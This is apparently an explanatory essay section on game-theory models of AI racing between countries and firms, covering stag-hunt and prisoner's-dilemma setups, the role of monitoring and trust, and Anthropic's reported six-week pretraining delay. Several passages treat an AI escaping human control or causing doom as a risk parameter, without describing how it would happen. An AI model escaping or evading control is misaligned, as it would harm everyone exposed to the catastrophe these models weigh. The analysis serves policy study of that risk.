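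Pausing alone looks futile in this model because a second builder adds nothing to the danger. The post's author accepts that the result changes if the loser's AI could also escape control. If each side's AI has an independent chance *q* of causing doom, and *D* is 9*W*, then pausing is better whatever the rival does once *q* exceeds about 11%. This version is closer to the running example, in which one side's restraint cuts the total risk from 18% to 10%. Much of the dispute about unilateral restraint depends on whether a second project adds danger of its own.

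Economists have studied how quickly each side needs to learn what the other is doing. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from these remarks and models two firms that keep improving a technology until each chooses to stop for good. The risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits depends on whichever firm's technology is more advanced, and it disappears only when both have stopped.

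If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a limited level of technology, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see it and stop too. If firms learn slowly enough that a rival has stopped, neither may ever stop, and disaster is then certain. Fast monitoring prevents this but creates a smaller problem, because each firm would like to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

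Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that suspect their rival may be a type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels, stopping immediately and racing for ever are both equilibria. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race for ever. So inspections may fail if each government already believes that the other would never stop. These trust results assume a constant rate of danger, which suits a technology with an unknown breaking point better than one that becomes steadily more dangerous.

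### RAND's neutral model

In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of RAND wanted a model that people on both sides of the policy debate could use. Two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that takes resources away from reducing risk. One of them is certain to build AGI, so they are choosing only how fast to go. The country that gets there first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower country has a chance *x* of less than a half of being first. If they choose the same pace, their chances are equal. If either accelerates, both bear a shared loss that represents the added risk of catastrophe.

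The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > shared cost

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone. If the shared cost is greater, the game is a stag hunt, and two baseline countries have no reason to accelerate.

In the running example, *A* is 1 and *B* is 0.6. If accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 70%, it gains 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.08. An extra 8 percentage points of catastrophe risk would lower the expected value by about 0.07, since the average surviving future is worth 0.88. Each country therefore accelerates, and both end up with the even chance they started with but have lost about 0.07. The dilemma disappears if accelerating adds more than about 9 percentage points of risk. As in the stag hunt, a country that thinks its rival is equally likely to accelerate or not has reason to hold back only if the shared loss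 is above 0.16, twice the gain from accelerating alone.

Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again and again until somebody builds AGI. In every round without AGI, each country earns something from its progress so far. Suppose both countries stick to one pace throughout, and let *p* be the chance that a round passes without AGI. Steady development is then stable if what it earns in a round exceeds what accelerating alone would earn by more than

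[(1 − *p*) / *p*] × [(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) − shared cost]

In the example, the second bracket is about 0.01. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, steady development needs to yield only about 0.001 more than acceleration. If the chance is 90%, it needs to yield about 0.09 more. So when accelerating is advantageous, cooperation becomes harder as AGI gets closer, which is a reason to negotiate early.

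Each country can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates once. This threat deters cheating when AGI is still far off, both countries gain more from steady development than from a race, and each can detect the other's acceleration. Abraham and colleagues conclude that incentives will favour speed until governments share an understanding of the danger and can verify each other's commitments.

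Their model assumes that both countries agree about the risks and rewards, and that one country accelerating is as dangerous as two. They list both assumptions among those that future work could change. If two countries accelerating were more dangerous than one, a cautious country would have more reason to go slowly even if its rival did not.

### Racing for a prize that isn't worth having

A side may keep racing even when it expects success to do more harm than good. In the stag-hunt model with *D* at 9*W* and a 15% risk of doom, building alone has an expected value of −0.5*W*. But if the rival will build anyway, pausing has an expected value of −2.2*W* and building −1.35*W*, so the preferred side still builds.

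*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds a similar result in a model of competing firms. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but takes longer. When a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, the industry spends more of it on speed and AGI becomes more dangerous. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative for the firm that does it, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

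This could explain why company leaders warn about AI while spending billions on it, and why they might sincerely want rules that bind everyone. However, some such rules, like limits on computing power, could make AGI less safe when only a few firms are competing. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but below the critical number of firms it also makes AGI safer, because the firms can do more safety work.

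One-sided restraint looks more promising in the model than in the stag hunt. If a firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. Pace is a matter of degree, so a cautious firm can slow down without leaving the race.

Caution has less influence in an earlier model by one of the same economists, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025). Players compete through an activity that threatens everyone once it passes an unknown level. They all end up choosing the same level, even if some value the prize more than others, and only the most reckless player determines which levels are equilibria. Extra competitors make the players less reckless in this model, the opposite of the effect in the later one, so neither result is a safe basis for deciding how many companies there should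 be.

### Options besides racing and losing

Racing is easiest to defend when the only alternative is defeat. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who believe they face that choice might accept a double-digit risk of losing control. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that this belief is wrong and that racing is not even in a country's own interest.

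Its argument has three parts. Racing is more dangerous than its supporters think, because it makes nuclear conflict more likely and technical safety research less likely to succeed. The prize may also be smaller than they think, because it isn't clear that the winner would gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. And countries can cooperate instead, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence to back up their agreements. An agreement that stops a rival from gaining a decisive advantage gives a country much of what it hoped to gain by racing.

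Doubts about the prize have a large effect in the stag-hunt model. If winning and losing both matter half as much, *D* rises from 9*W* to 18*W*, and the two thresholds fall from 10% and 18% to about 5% and 10%. The same doubts weaken part of the argument about nuclear conflict, because a country has less reason to attack a leader that can't dominate it. The danger would remain if governments wrongly believed that victory was decisive.

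Whether cooperation is a real alternative to racing depends on how likely it is to succeed and how much is lost if it fails. Suppose the preferred side in the running example tries to negotiate before it races. An agreement would cut the risk of catastrophe to 5% and give each side an even chance of winning, for an expected value of 0.76. If the talks fail, the preferred side races late, with a 65% chance of winning instead of 70%. Negotiating first then has a higher expected value than racing at once if the talks have more than about a 30% chance of success. For a government with a *k* of 1.5, which would otherwise race, a 22% chance is enough. Even 22% may be optimistic for talks between the United States and China, although both would lose from a catastrophe. In niplav's model, which made different assumptions about persuasion, about 12% was enough.

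### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026, Anthropic provided a real case of one competitor slowing down. Amodei announced that the company had delayed *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage in full. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei called six weeks very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and said that no incident had prompted the decision.

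Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect it to delay dangerous capabilities by only a few days. Their model gives a median of two to three days, which they think is a slight underestimate (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The delay is short because Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, and most of the progress continues with it.

Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland expects this to matter more. He estimates that if the wait continued throughout the period of fastest progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence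 by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so the two estimates are not independent.

The delay had little effect on the calendar, which suggests that it also did little to weaken Anthropic's position. One reader of the announcement defended the company's refusal to stop altogether, arguing that stopping alone is a bad bet if AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60% chance when somebody else does. But the same figures can justify a short delay. Even if the delay lowers Anthropic's chance of finishing first from 40% to 35%, which is probably too large a drop for six weeks, it is worthwhile if the extra work raises the chance that Anthropic's AI goes well from 80% to about 83%.

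Its value as a signal depends on whether competitors believe it. Another reader asked how anyone could tell a real delay from a normal gap between training runs, and a third answered that somebody inside the company would expose a fake one. Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, which would let competitors rely on more than the company's word. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Fortune (2026) in September, after an earlier round of temporary slowdowns, that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

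Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Lifland favours pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race whatever happened, the United States would resume, but only as fast as it had to to stay ahead.
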